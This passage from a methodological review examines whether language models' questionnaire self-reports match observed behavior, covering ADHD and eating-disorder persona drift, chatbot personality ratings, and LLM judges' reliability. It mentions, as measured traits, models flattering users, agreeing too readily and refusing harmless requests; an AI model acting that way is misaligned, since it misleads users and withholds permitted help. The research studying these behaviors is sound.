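Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues used the Conners' Adult ADHD Rating Scales, a clinical questionnaire with one form for the person being assessed and another for someone close to them. According to *Assessing ADHD symptoms in children and adults*, both forms of the long version have the same items and the same answer scale, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (very much). The researchers scored the 12 items of the ADHD Index, which best distinguish people with ADHD from people without a clinical condition. Totals run from 0 to 36.

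Disagreement between a self-report and an observer rating is easier to interpret when the two forms have the same items. Serapio-García and colleagues compared a questionnaire with a text-analysis tool, and a low correlation between two such instruments could just mean that they define the trait differently. Their scores also can't be subtracted from each other, because a point on one isn't equivalent to a point on the other. Matched forms avoid both problems. *Cognitive Underperformance in a Mixed Neuropsychiatric Sample at Diagnostic Evaluation*, a study of adults at an ADHD clinic, uses the difference between the two ADHD Index scores as a measure of disagreement.

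The match is imperfect because a human observer has usually known the person for years, while the LLM raters had only a text. If the text contains nothing about an item, a rater may answer 0, which lowers the total. A constant gap between the forms is therefore weak evidence that the persona has failed. A gap that grows during a conversation is more informative, because constant differences between the forms can't explain the growth.

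### Scores from a single narrative

In the first experiment, seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, each wrote a first-person account of a typical workday and then filled in the self-report. They did this with a high, moderate or low persona, or with no persona in the default condition. The high persona's prompt described someone who "frequently" struggles to pay attention and "regularly" makes careless mistakes. The moderate version used "sometimes" and "occasionally", and the low version described someone who generally has no such symptoms. The researchers also wrote each persona as ratings out of 7 and as a paraphrase. With 50 runs for each combination of model and prompt, they obtained 3,473 usable accounts.

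Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro then read each account, without seeing the persona prompt, and filled in the observer form. The researchers averaged the three models' scores. The table also includes results from the second experiment, which used conversations.

| Persona | Self-report, narrative | Observers, narrative | Self-report, turn 6 to turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 to turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
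| Low | 1.22 | 0.35 | 0.76 to 0.94 | 0.10 to 0.29 |
| Default | 14.7 | 2.19 | 14.9 to 15.3 | 1.38 to 1.79 |
| Moderate | 18.5 | 15.6 | 16.8 to 16.8 | 13.2 to 10.8 |
| High | 29.0 | 20.0 | 28.2 to 28.4 | 17.5 to 14.0 |

The default models' self-reports are closer to the moderate persona's than to the low persona's, yet observers found almost no symptoms in the models' accounts. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues take the self-report score of 14.7 to mean that models report a moderate level of ADHD characteristics without being assigned any. A habit of choosing the two middle options could produce the same score. A model that answers all twelve items with 1 or 2 will score between 12 and 24, whatever its characteristics.

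For the high persona, the nine-point gap between self-report and observers depends heavily on the rater. Claude rated these accounts 22.3 on average and GPT 5.1 rated them 16.2, so the gap would have been 6.7 points with Claude as the only rater and 12.8 with GPT 5.1.

Moreover, the observers judged inattentiveness from a model's account of its own workday, not from its behavior. Such an account is itself a self-description, in prose instead of numbers. The study therefore compares what a model writes about its character when answering fixed questions with what it writes when it can choose what to mention.

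### How much of the variation comes from the persona

A variance decomposition divides the differences among all the scores between their possible sources. For the narratives, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues modeled each score as

score = overall mean + persona effect + model effect + prompt-format effect + residual,

and estimated how much of the total variance each term contributed. The residual is whatever the other terms leave unexplained, mainly differences between runs of the same model with the same prompt. For the conversations they added terms for the individual conversation and the turn. The figures are percentages.

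| Source | Self-report, narrative | Observers, narrative | Self-report, conversation | Observers, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 92.3 | 89.5 | 90.8 | 80.3 |
| Model | 0.3 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Prompt format | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Conversation | – | – | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Turn | – | – | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Residual | 6.8 | 7.2 | 2.6 | 6.9 |

The persona matters far more than the model or the prompt format. But how much it matters depends on how different the personas are, and the researchers chose personas from nearly opposite ends of the scale.

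If the study had included only the moderate and high personas, persona would have explained less of the variance in observer ratings than in self-reports. The variance between two equal-sized groups whose means differ by *d* is *d*²/4. For self-reports, that is 10.5²/4 = 27.6, and the average variance within the two groups is 11.3, so persona would account for 27.6 / (27.6 + 11.3) = 71 percent of the total variance. For observer ratings, the means differ by only 4.4 points, and persona would account for 31 percent. Observers can easily tell personas with ADHD from those without it, but they have much more trouble telling moderate cases from severe ones.

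### From turn 6 to turn 18

The second experiment had 1,370 conversations of 18 turns. The other party was a model instructed to ask short, open questions and offer no opinions. Self-reports hardly changed between turn 6 and turn 18. Observer ratings of the high persona fell by 3.5 points, a fifth of their starting value, and those of the moderate persona fell by 2.4. Ratings of the low persona started near the bottom of the scale, so they could hardly fall.

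The high persona's score fell by 5.5 points for GPT 5.1, 4.8 for Llama 3.3 70B, 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro.

Observer ratings are less stable over the conversation than Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues conclude. They infer high stability because the conversation turn accounts for only 1.3 percent of the variance in the ratings. But their model estimates one turn effect for all personas, so it averages the decline in two conditions with the slight increases in the other two. The very large difference between the low and high personas also makes any other source of variation look small.

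The raters agreed less as the conversations went on. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater fell from .83 at turn 6 to .75 at turn 12 and .69 at turn 18. Part of the drop was inevitable, because an ICC falls when the subjects become more alike, and the high and moderate personas were moving toward the low one. If the raters had disagreed only as much as before, the ICC at turn 18 would have been about .77, based on a rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations. The rest of the drop suggests that the later text was harder to rate consistently.

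To check the LLM raters, five psychologists with master's degrees rated 20 of the workday narratives without knowing the personas. They agreed with each other at .92, and their average agreed with the LLM raters' average at .95, though the confidence interval for the second figure is wide (.57 to .99). Six narratives came from each of the three personas and two from the default, so most of the differences were large and easy to see. The check supports the LLM raters' scores for single narratives, but the psychologists didn't rate any of the conversations, so the evidence for the decline over 18 turns comes only from LLM ratings.

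### Why the observer ratings fall

Researchers call this kind of change persona drift, and it also occurs outside clinical characters. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues that found significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B talked to itself.

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues suggest that the models may slide back toward average or socially desirable behavior, but they also list explanations in which the character doesn't change. The conversation may move to topics that give the character fewer chances to show symptoms, and a partner who asks only neutral questions may draw out fewer of them. The raters at turn 18 also read everything up to that point, so they may have judged a long text differently from a short one.

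Their follow-up rules out the last of these explanations. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had five models play students telling a friend about their school day over nine exchanges. The raters saw only the latest three exchanges, but their ratings of the high persona still fell by 4.0 points, while self-reports changed by 0.1.

In another condition, the researchers replaced the friend with nine fixed questions about lectures, group work and homework, and observer ratings of the high persona fell by only 0.1. The models could evidently still produce the symptoms late in the conversation in response to relevant questions. This supports the explanation that open conversation offered fewer opportunities to show them, though the fixed questions are also fairly direct prompts for the behavior the raters score. A trainee teacher chatting with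 the simulated student might not ask such questions.

The topic also seems to affect drift in models without an assigned character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the activations of three open models along a direction related to the role they play. The activations moved away from the usual assistant role most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and generally stayed stable in conversations about coding.

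However, lack of opportunity may not explain everything. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They used only observer ratings, on a longer ADHD scale with a maximum score of 54. Without intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 in the first four turns to 7.6 in the last four, even though the persona was in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start) throughout.

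Repeating the full persona text before some replies slowed the decline by 35 to 38 percent, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22 to 27 percent, so the position of the persona text matters too. But the inserted text also included an instruction for the agent to talk about its experiences at school, so it may have worked partly by bringing the conversation back to the subject.

A third method slowed the decline by 87 percent. A separate model reviewed the latest ratings item by item and instructed the agent to show certain behaviors more or less. The raters then scored the same items, so this method comes close to coaching the agent for the test, and the result doesn't establish that the agent became a more convincing student.

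### A stable self-report with the persona still in the prompt

A model can answer the questionnaire at turn 18 using the same description of its character that it used at turn 6. Its self-report would then be stable even if the conversation had no effect on its answers, so a stable self-report doesn't show that it reflects the model's behavior in the conversation.

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues argue in the follow-up that the stability is more than repetition. The persona prompts describe restlessness and lapses of attention, while some items cover quite different things, such as avoiding new challenges for lack of confidence. To answer these consistently, a model has to infer what else is likely to be true of such a person. This is a reasonable point, but a model could make the same inferences about a stranger from a written description, as with Huang and Hadfi's adjectives.

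The models also weren't copying their earlier answers, at least in the follow-up, because the researchers gave the questionnaire each time on a separate copy of the conversation that didn't contain those answers.

The default condition in the first study gives some idea of how much the persona text contributes, because models in that condition had no description to consult. Their average self-report rose by only 0.4 points, but Gemini 3 Pro's score rose by 3.2 points and Llama 3.3 70B's fell by 2.5. With the high persona, no model's score changed by more than 1 point. There were only about 20 default conversations per model, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern is what we would expect if the description keeps the answers stable.

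Researchers could test whether the persona prompt keeps the self-reports stable by removing it just before the last questionnaire and leaving the conversation in place. If the self-reported scores then fell to the level of the observer ratings, the earlier stability came from the prompt.

Until someone does this, the designer of a simulated classroom can't rely on stable self-reports to find out whether the students still seem inattentive.

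### ADHD symptoms and personality traits

ADHD is a convenient test case because its diagnostic criteria list concrete behaviors, such as interrupting people and losing things. It overlaps with the Big Five but isn't equivalent to any one trait. *ADHD Symptoms in Childhood and Big Five Personality Traits in Adolescence* cites a meta-analysis in which ADHD correlated at −.43 with conscientiousness, .39 with neuroticism and −.31 with agreeableness. Conscientiousness, the strongest correlate, therefore accounts for only 18 percent of the variance in ADHD (.43 squared). *Adult ADHD and emerging models of maladaptive personality*, which pooled 13 studies, found large differences between adults with and without ADHD in negative emotionality and in a trait close to conscientiousness, but a negligible difference in openness.

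The ADHD Index therefore can't replace a personality questionnaire, and its exact figures shouldn't be applied to extraversion or openness. But the general finding, that self-reports can stay level while visible expression fades, may well apply to traits too, because nothing in the procedure is specific to ADHD. How much a trait fades probably depends on how far it is from the model's usual manner. A conscientious or agreeable character is much closer to a typical assistant's prose than a disorganized, impulsive one, and might not fade at all. Testing both ends of each Big Five trait would show whether models drift mainly toward their usual manner.

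### Simulated patients with known scores

The ADHD personas had no correct score. But *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) based its personas on five published cases of women whose scores on the Eating Disorder Examination Questionnaire (0 to 6) were known. The prompts did not include those scores.

Over nine exchanges, self-reports rose in four of five models, by 0.08 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 0.09 for GPT 5.4, 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.22 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT OSS 120B's self-reports fell by 0.09 points, which was not statistically significant. The increases are small, but they show that a conversation can affect self-reports even with the persona in the prompt.

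The direction may have to do with the fixed questions, which asked about food throughout, so every answer added more about eating. The ADHD follow-up fits this explanation. Its self-reports showed no significant trend in open conversation but rose slightly with fixed questions, by about half a point out of 36 in a workplace version.

The rise also made the scores less accurate. With the full case description, the average self-report in single narratives was already 0.70 to 1.81 points too high, depending on the model. The models came close to the real score of 5.25 for the most severe case, but gave the mildest case between 4.08 and 5.37 when its real score was 2.64. Yet repeated runs agreed very closely, and on average 30 percent of the items in each condition received the same answer in all 50 runs. The models gave nearly every patient the maximum score for worries about weight and body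 shape, and distinguished between patients mainly by how strictly they dieted.

The variance decomposition differs greatly from the one for ADHD. The case accounted for 14 percent of the variance in self-reports and the model for 49 percent. The cases were less extreme than the ADHD personas, which lowers their share of the variance, but the models also narrowed the differences between cases. The real scores ranged over 2.61 points, and the average self-reports over 0.56.

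Without a persona, GPT 5.4 scored itself 0 in 47 of 50 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 5.45 after the same questions about food. When the researchers told Gemini to be a healthy young woman, it scored 0 every time. We can evidently learn little about a model's lasting characteristics from its default self-report on a clinical scale.

Observers gave the patients an average of 5.15, compared with 5.20 in the self-reports, so there was almost no gap, unlike with ADHD. The instructions may explain this. The questionnaire has no observer form, so Haase and colleagues told the raters to imagine being the patient and fill in the self-report form. In effect, the raters were also playing the patient, but from the transcript instead of the case description.

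The raters agreed poorly with each other, with ICCs between .14 and .43. This is again partly because the scores varied little, since most of the patients scored close to the top and the raters had few differences to agree on.

Haase and colleagues conclude that the exaggeration is already in the narratives and that the raters report it accurately. Alternatively, the raters may have recognized an eating disorder and filled in the form for a typical severe patient, as the models playing the patients seem to have done. A clinical psychologist on the team found the narratives realistic, but only language models scored them on the questionnaire.

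## Self-descriptions compared with ratings by people

The studies so far have used few human ratings. Huang and Hadfi had people rate only 16 samples of dialogue, and the psychologists in the first ADHD study rated 20 written accounts. Two larger studies compared models' self-reports with the impressions of people who had talked with the models or read their replies.

### 500 chatbots and 500 people

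In *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) built 500 chatbots on GPT-4o, each designed to have a different personality. The chatbots answered three personality questionnaires made for people. Five hundred human participants used them for five kinds of task and rated the chatbots' personality and the quality of the interaction.

The chatbots' self-reports correlated only weakly with the personality that participants perceived and with the quality of the interaction. Zou and colleagues conclude that these results cast doubt on the self-reports' criterion validity and predictive validity, which here means how well a score forecasts an outcome that matters to users.

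Chance is unlikely to explain such a result. With 500 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval around a weak correlation extends about .09 in each direction, compared with about .50 for 16 cases. A badly chosen questionnaire is also unlikely to explain it, since there were three questionnaires.

Strangers' ratings also correlate weakly with people's self-reports. In the studies that Connelly and Ones collected, the correlation was at most .23 when strangers knew the person only through text. In the chatbot study, there were as many participants as chatbots, so each chatbot may have had only one rater. Two strangers' ratings of the same person's extraversion correlate at about .40. If that is the reliability of one rater, even a perfect self-report couldn't correlate with the rating above √.40 ≈ .63.

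However, the chatbots had assigned personalities, which should differ more visibly than those of ordinary people. A developer who wants users to find a chatbot warm also needs to know what users will think of it. If the questionnaire doesn't predict that, it matters little in practice whether the cause is noisy ratings or poor self-description.

The weak correlation with interaction quality is harder to interpret, because a trait doesn't have to affect quality at all. A talkative travel planner might please one user and annoy another. Perceived personality may well be more closely related to quality than self-reports are, but that comparison isn't quite fair if the same person rates both personality and quality. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which developed a measure of how much a chatbot flatters its users, participants rated a chatbot on a ten-item Big Five questionnaire and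 also rated how useful and enjoyable talking with it would be. People who like a chatbot may rate it as both agreeable and useful, and the two ratings will then correlate even if its agreeableness didn't make it more useful.

Zou and colleagues also found that the task matters, and they recommend assessing a chatbot's personality during interactions in the setting where people will use it. Similarly, Nagao and colleagues found that an agent's role changed how open it seemed. A questionnaire item such as "Start conversations" doesn't specify whether the chatbot is planning a trip or conducting a job interview.

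### Questionnaires written for language models

The chatbots' questionnaires asked about human traits, which may be the wrong traits to measure in a chatbot. For example, it's unclear what "Am the life of the party" should mean for a program that answers coding questions. If models differ mainly in other ways, such as how often they refuse requests, their Big Five scores might not match their behavior even if they described themselves well. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the use of Big Five tests on models and notes that the results already inform claims about AI governance.

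Earlier attempts to adapt personality tests to models mostly changed the format. In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a test with 8,000 model-written yes-or-no questions about the respondent. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) argues that such self-assessments may not reflect behavior in real situations. It introduced TRAIT, the forced-choice test that Popa and colleagues later used. TRAIT changes the format but still measures human traits. *LMLPA* (2024) also questions whether self-report suits language models, and proposes assessing their personality from the language they produce.

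In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, a June 2026 preprint, the independent researcher Juan Manuel Contreras kept the Likert format but replaced human traits with ones that describe typical model behavior. He reasoned that if models' self-reports on these traits still don't match what they do, human trait words can't be the cause of the mismatch.

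Contreras started from behaviors that earlier research had found to differ between models, such as agreeing with users too readily, refusing harmless requests and adding information nobody asked for. These became 12 provisional topics, each with 20 statements and 5 short scenarios (300 items in total). One statement is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for."

The statements describe things an observer could see, so they use "I tend to" instead of "I feel". They don't include "always" or "never", because absolute statements tend to get the same answer from every model. They are also worded so that a model doesn't have to admit a fault. For example, a statement about refusals mentions declining requests that others might accept, but doesn't call the refusals unnecessary.

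The respondents were 25 models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered every item 30 times, in a new conversation each time, and also completed the 44-item Big Five Inventory. The models had no personas, so this study, unlike the one by Zou and colleagues, is about default models.

Contreras ran the factor analysis on the 240 statements and weighted the repeated runs so that each model counted once. A common statistical rule gave 19 factors, many of them tiny, so Contreras compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose five. The five factors use 100 of the statements.

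| Factor | Statements | Alpha | Intended meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | .972 | adapts to the user and engages |
| Deference | 26 | .974 | stays within the request and withholds its own judgment |
| Guardedness | 16 | .936 | is cautious and declines unclear requests |
| Boldness | 10 | .930 | is original, confident and opinionated |
| Verbosity | 19 | .940 | adds introductions, disclaimers and offers |

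The first 15 runs and the last 15 gave nearly the same factors. Both halves came from the same 25 models, so this shows that the models answer consistently, but other models might produce different factors. When Contreras left out one developer at a time, most factors changed little. The exception was verbosity, whose similarity index fell to .61 without OpenAI's four models (values of .95 or more count as equivalent).

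### Scores that depend on agreeing

Contreras wrote about half of the statements in reverse to guard against acquiescence. But in the final questionnaire, all the statements of a factor count in the same direction, which affects all the later results. Agreeing with any guardedness, boldness or verbosity statement raises the score for that factor, and agreeing with any responsiveness or deference statement lowers it. A model that answered 5 to everything would score 5 on the first three factors and 1 on the other two.

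Some statements with nearly opposite meanings have the same effect on a model's score. Its responsiveness score falls if it agrees that it treats instructions as a starting point, and also if it agrees that it follows them exactly as stated. Its boldness score rises if it agrees that it speaks plainly without qualifications, and also if it agrees that it adds reminders that individual situations differ.

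The deference scores were low, ranging from 1.01 to 1.98, which Contreras takes to mean that every model rejects a deferential description of itself. In the original answers, however, the models agreed with the 26 statements, with averages from 4.02 to 4.99. Many of those statements describe good practice, such as matching the length of an answer to the question and correcting errors directly.

If some models agree more readily than others, responsiveness and deference should correlate positively with each other and negatively with the other three scores. The three largest correlations between the factor scores fit this pattern: −.64 between deference and guardedness, −.63 between responsiveness and boldness, and .43 between responsiveness and deference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is above average on responsiveness and deference and below average on the rest, which would be expected of a model that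 agreed less readily than the others. MiMo-V2-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, has the opposite profile.

Acquiescence can't be the whole explanation, because the remaining correlations were all .28 or smaller. Most of the responsiveness statements also overlap somewhat in content, since they describe an assistant that does the minimum. Contreras acknowledges that acquiescence may have inflated the alphas, and advises treating boldness and verbosity as scales without reversed items. According to the published key, the other three scales have no reversed items either.

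### Ratings of 2,500 replies

To measure behavior, Contreras wrote 20 requests in the style of ordinary users, four for each factor. In one, the user plans to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes and asks for thoughts, so the model can defer or object. Others ask for a thriller scene about a fake driver's license (guardedness), a name for an accounting department's kickball team (boldness) and the difference between a crocodile and an alligator (verbosity). Each model answered every request five times, for 2,500 replies in total.

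A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies. Each person read six and rated them on five statements, one per factor, such as "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked" for guardedness. This gave a median of 37 ratings per model. Three of the 25 models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also rated the full set of replies on the same statements, except that each skipped replies from its own company's models.

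Raters agreed only modestly about individual replies, with ICCs from .18 for responsiveness to .43 for guardedness. The comparison with self-reports uses each model's average rating, which is more reliable. Contreras estimated the reliability of these averages by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into random halves, correlating the two sets of averages across the 25 models, and applying the Spearman–Brown formula.

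| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges | Reliability of people's ratings | Self-report and people, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 | .26 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 | .71 |
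| Mean | .09 | .13 | .51 | – | – |

People and LLM judges agree fairly well about how the models behave, with an average correlation of .51. Self-reports correlate with people's ratings at only .09, with a confidence interval from −.07 to .18. If the ratings were pure noise, people and judges would not agree, so the models evidently differed in behavior in ways that the self-reports could have matched.

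The interval for the average across the five factors rules out moderate agreement. The figures for single factors are much less certain, with intervals that extend roughly .35 to .45 in each direction.

### The exception for verbosity

For the last column, Contreras corrected the correlations for unreliable measurement, using the stability of the self-reports over repeated runs as their reliability. For verbosity, this reliability is .994, and that of people's ratings is .31. The highest correlation one could expect to observe is therefore √(.994 × .31) = .56, and the corrected correlation is .40 / .56 = .71. On this estimate, models describe their verbosity quite well, and noise in the ratings makes the observed correlation much lower.

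The correction also widens the interval. The observed correlation of .40 has an interval from −.18 to .70, and dividing both ends by .56 gives −.32 to 1.25. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate negative relation to a perfect positive one.

Repeating one wording also overstates the reliability of a self-report, and Contreras didn't test other wordings. If the reliability across wordings were .60, the maximum observable correlation would be √(.60 × .31) = .43 and the corrected correlation would be .93.

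Much of the correlation between self-reported and rated verbosity comes from one model, GPT-5.4 Nano. Its self-reported verbosity is 3.7 standard deviations below average, and people also rated it the least verbose of the 25 models. Calculated from the standardized scores that Contreras published for each model, the correlation is about .35 for all 25, close to the reported .40, but about .11 without GPT-5.4 Nano. When Contreras compared the models on each of the 20 requests separately, the correlation averaged .22, reliably above zero, though it was positive on only 13 requests. All 20 comparisons used the same self-reports, including GPT-5.4 Nano's.

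Word counts support the self-reports even less. Self-reported verbosity correlated at .12 with reply length and at .35 with the number of times a model offered further help. People's verbosity ratings correlated with length at .44, so length affects how verbose a model seems. Contreras concludes that the self-reports reflect unrequested extras more than length.

If verbosity is a real exception, it may be because its self-report statements closely match what the raters judged. Raters judged whether the AI "provided more information than what was asked for", which is almost the same as one of the questionnaire's statements. For deference, they judged whether the AI deferred to the user instead of offering its own judgment, but many of the self-report statements are about formatting, warmth and apologies.

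### The result for guardedness

The correction makes the result for guardedness look more conclusive. People's ratings of guardedness were the most reliable of the five, at .62, and the self-reports' stability was .975. The maximum observable correlation is therefore √(.975 × .62) = .78, and the corrected correlation is −.14 / .78 = −.18. Noise in the ratings could weaken a positive correlation, but correcting for it here leaves the correlation negative.

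Self-descriptions and people's ratings differed widely for some models. On guardedness, Llama 4 Maverick's self-description scored slightly below average, but people rated it 1.9 standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6's self-description scored 2.0 standard deviations below average, but people rated it slightly above average.

Contreras suggests that developers train models to value caution more strongly than brevity, so models may describe themselves as careful whether or not they are. This would explain why models' self-ratings of guardedness don't match observers' ratings, even though observers can see the trait. In people, self-ratings and observer ratings usually agree most on visible traits.

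However, the ratings may not have measured caution. The statement was about holding back from what was asked, and a short or generic answer could seem to hold back without being cautious. People's ratings of guardedness and responsiveness correlate at about −.75 across the 25 models in the published scores, which is poor discriminant validity for two factors that were almost unrelated in the self-reports. For both statements, people may have been rating how thorough or helpful an answer seemed.

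Only four of the 20 requests were written to bring out guardedness, and others, such as a question on crocodiles, gave the models little to be cautious about. On those four, self-reports correlated with people's ratings at .35, with an interval from −.05 to .62, and the correlation was positive for each request. Contreras doesn't treat this as a finding, because the typical model had only about seven ratings on these requests and the result isn't significant after a correction for multiple tests. But a match would be most likely on these requests, so the negative figure for all 20 is weaker evidence than it seems.

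Contreras also counted phrases that signal refusal or deflection, including advice to consult a doctor or lawyer. This count correlated at .39 with self-reported guardedness and at −.42 with people's ratings of the models' guardedness. Contreras rejected the count as invalid because it contradicted people's ratings, which is reasonable only if those ratings measured caution. The .39 correlation isn't good evidence for the self-reports either. Its interval includes zero, and models that described themselves as more guarded also wrote longer replies (a correlation of .46), which have more room for such phrases.

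### Why responsiveness matches the judges better

On responsiveness, self-reports correlated much more strongly with the judges' ratings (.53) than with people's ratings (.18). The judges and the self-reports may share something that people's ratings lack, or the two correlations may differ by chance.

Suppose that all three scores measure one common quality, each with its own independent error. Let *s*, *p* and *j* be the loadings of the self-reports, people's ratings and judges' ratings on that quality, none of them negative. The correlation between any two scores is then the product of their loadings:

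*r*(self, people) = *s* × *p*

*r*(self, judges) = *s* × *j*

*r*(people, judges) = *p* × *j*

Multiplying the last two correlations gives *s* × *p* × *j*². Since a loading can't be greater than 1, *j*² can't be either, and so

*r*(self, people) ≥ *r*(self, judges) × *r*(people, judges).

If self-reports, the judges' ratings and people's ratings all reflect a single common quality, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings must be at least the product of the other two correlations. For responsiveness, that minimum is .53 × .59 = .31 (.32 with unrounded figures), but the observed correlation is .18. To fit a single common quality, *j*², the squared correlation between the judges' ratings and that quality, would have to be .53 × .59 / .18 = 1.74, which is impossible because a squared correlation cannot exceed 1.

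Noisy human ratings can't explain this on their own. Noise lowers *p*, which appears once on each side of the inequality, so both sides shrink by the same proportion.

The correlations are uncertain, though, because they come from only 25 models. Contreras resampled the models 10,000 times and recalculated the difference between the observed correlation and the minimum. The difference was −.14, with an interval from −.36 to .07. The interval includes zero, so a single common quality remains possible. Excluding zero would take about 60 models if the difference stayed the same and the interval narrowed at the usual rate, and probably more because models from the same developer resemble each other.

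A direct comparison of .53 and .18 gave *p* = .042, but this tested only one of five factors and would not be significant after correcting for testing all five. An earlier version of the study had reported a clear violation of the minimum, but Contreras had mistakenly left some statements unreversed when calculating the scores. Fixing the error reduced the violation to its present size and also removed a positive correlation for guardedness.

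The published scores also contain a discrepancy. When calculated from the table of standardized scores for each model, the correlation between self-reported responsiveness and ratings is .24 for both people and judges, and agreement between people and judges is only .10 instead of .59. Contreras may have averaged the ratings differently for the table, but doesn't explain the difference. Anyone who wants to rely on the result should first recalculate it from the original ratings, which are public.

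If the pattern is real, simple features of the text don't explain it. After Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, the correlation of self-reports with LLM judges' ratings rose to .67, and their correlation with people's ratings rose to .30. Contreras suggests that training may give models a shared idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, which they use to describe themselves and to rate others. Alternatively, more capable models might be less likely to agree with every statement, which raises their responsiveness score, and might also write replies that LLM judges prefer.

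Scores can pass this test even if people and models mean different things by a trait. Huang and Hadfi's conscientiousness scores pass because self-reports correlated with people's ratings at .47, above the minimum of .39 (.90 × .43). Yet two people agreed with each other much better than with either the self-reports or the LLM observers.

### Statements and scenarios

Results from the 60 scenarios that Contreras left out of the factor analysis cast further doubt on the self-reports. Each scenario describes a user's request and four possible replies, and the model chooses the reply it would be most likely to give. The scenarios covered the same 12 topics as the statements, but the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −.07.

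We would expect this if the statements partly measured how readily a model agrees, because choosing between four replies doesn't involve agreeing with anything. The scenarios might then be the better self-report. Contreras didn't compare the scenario answers with people's ratings, although the published data include both. Scores based on only five scenarios per topic would be noisy, but a clear positive correlation with people's ratings would show that the problem is the statements, not asking models about themselves.

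The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. Human trait words aren't the only reason self-reports fail to match behavior, since scores without those words also failed to match it. But those scores have their own problem with agreement, so they don't show that a model can't describe what it does. The study also measured behavior on only 20 requests, and a different set might have produced different rankings.

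*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* proposes other reasons for the mismatch in earlier studies. Those studies measured broad traits, which predict specific acts poorly even in people, and they collected self-reports and observed behavior in separate conversations whose contexts had little in common. Both objections also apply to Contreras's study. Its statements are about specific behaviors, but each score averages 10 to 29 statements, and the models described themselves without seeing the users' requests. A closer test would compare each statement with a count of the behavior it describes, for instance by checking whether models that agree they often end by offering help with a related task do so more often than other models.

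## How reliable LLM raters are as observers

LLM judges may share an idea of a helpful assistant that people don't have, which is one explanation for the responsiveness result in the study of 25 models. If so, adding LLM judges would make the ratings more consistent without bringing them much closer to people's ratings.

### A bias that all raters share

Suppose several LLM raters score the extraversion of a set of agents, and each score is the sum of three unrelated parts:

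rating = true trait + shared bias + individual error.

The shared bias is the same for every rater but differs between agents. For example, every rater might score agents higher for using exclamation marks, whether or not those agents are otherwise outgoing. (Leniency that raised every agent's score equally would change the average but not the correlations.) Let the variances of the three parts be 1, 1 and 2.

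Two raters' scores share the trait and the bias, so their covariance is 1 + 1 = 2. Each rater's scores have a total variance of 4, so the two sets correlate at 2/4 = .50. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of seven raters a reliability of (7 × .50) / (1 + 6 × .50) = .875, which most researchers would accept.

Averaging *k* raters divides the variance of the individual error by *k* and leaves the other two parts unchanged, so the average has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2/*k*. Its covariance with the true trait is 1, the variance of the trait itself. The correlation with the true trait is therefore

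*r* = 1 / √(2 + 2/*k*).

| Raters | Reliability of the average | Correlation with the true trait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .50 | .50 |
| 5 | .83 | .65 |
| 7 | .875 | .66 |
| 15 | .94 | .68 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | .71 |

Adding raters can't raise the correlation between their average rating and the trait above 1/√2 = .71. If there were no bias and the trait had a variance of 2, seven raters would agree exactly as well as before, but their average would correlate with the trait at √.875 = .94. Researchers need evidence from outside the panel to distinguish these two cases, because agreement depends only on the sum of the trait and bias variances.

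Human raters can share biases too, but shared bias is probably a worse problem when all the observers are copies of one model, as in Huang and Hadfi's study.

### Judges who agree with each other more than with people

The variances above are invented, but *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in real ratings. Seventeen open models rated 1,600 machine-written news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Three experts and five crowd workers had already rated the same summaries. The researchers fitted a Rasch model to each panel's ratings, which estimates each summary's quality after allowing for how strict each rater is and how hard it is to score highly on each dimension.

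The reliability of the quality estimates was .948 for the LLM judges and .859 for people, yet the two sets of estimates correlated at only .37. The LLM estimates were more reliable largely because the LLM panel was larger. By the Spearman–Brown formula, 17 human raters would have reached about .93. Random error explains little of the low correlation, because correcting for it raises the correlation only to .37 / √(.948 × .859) = .41.

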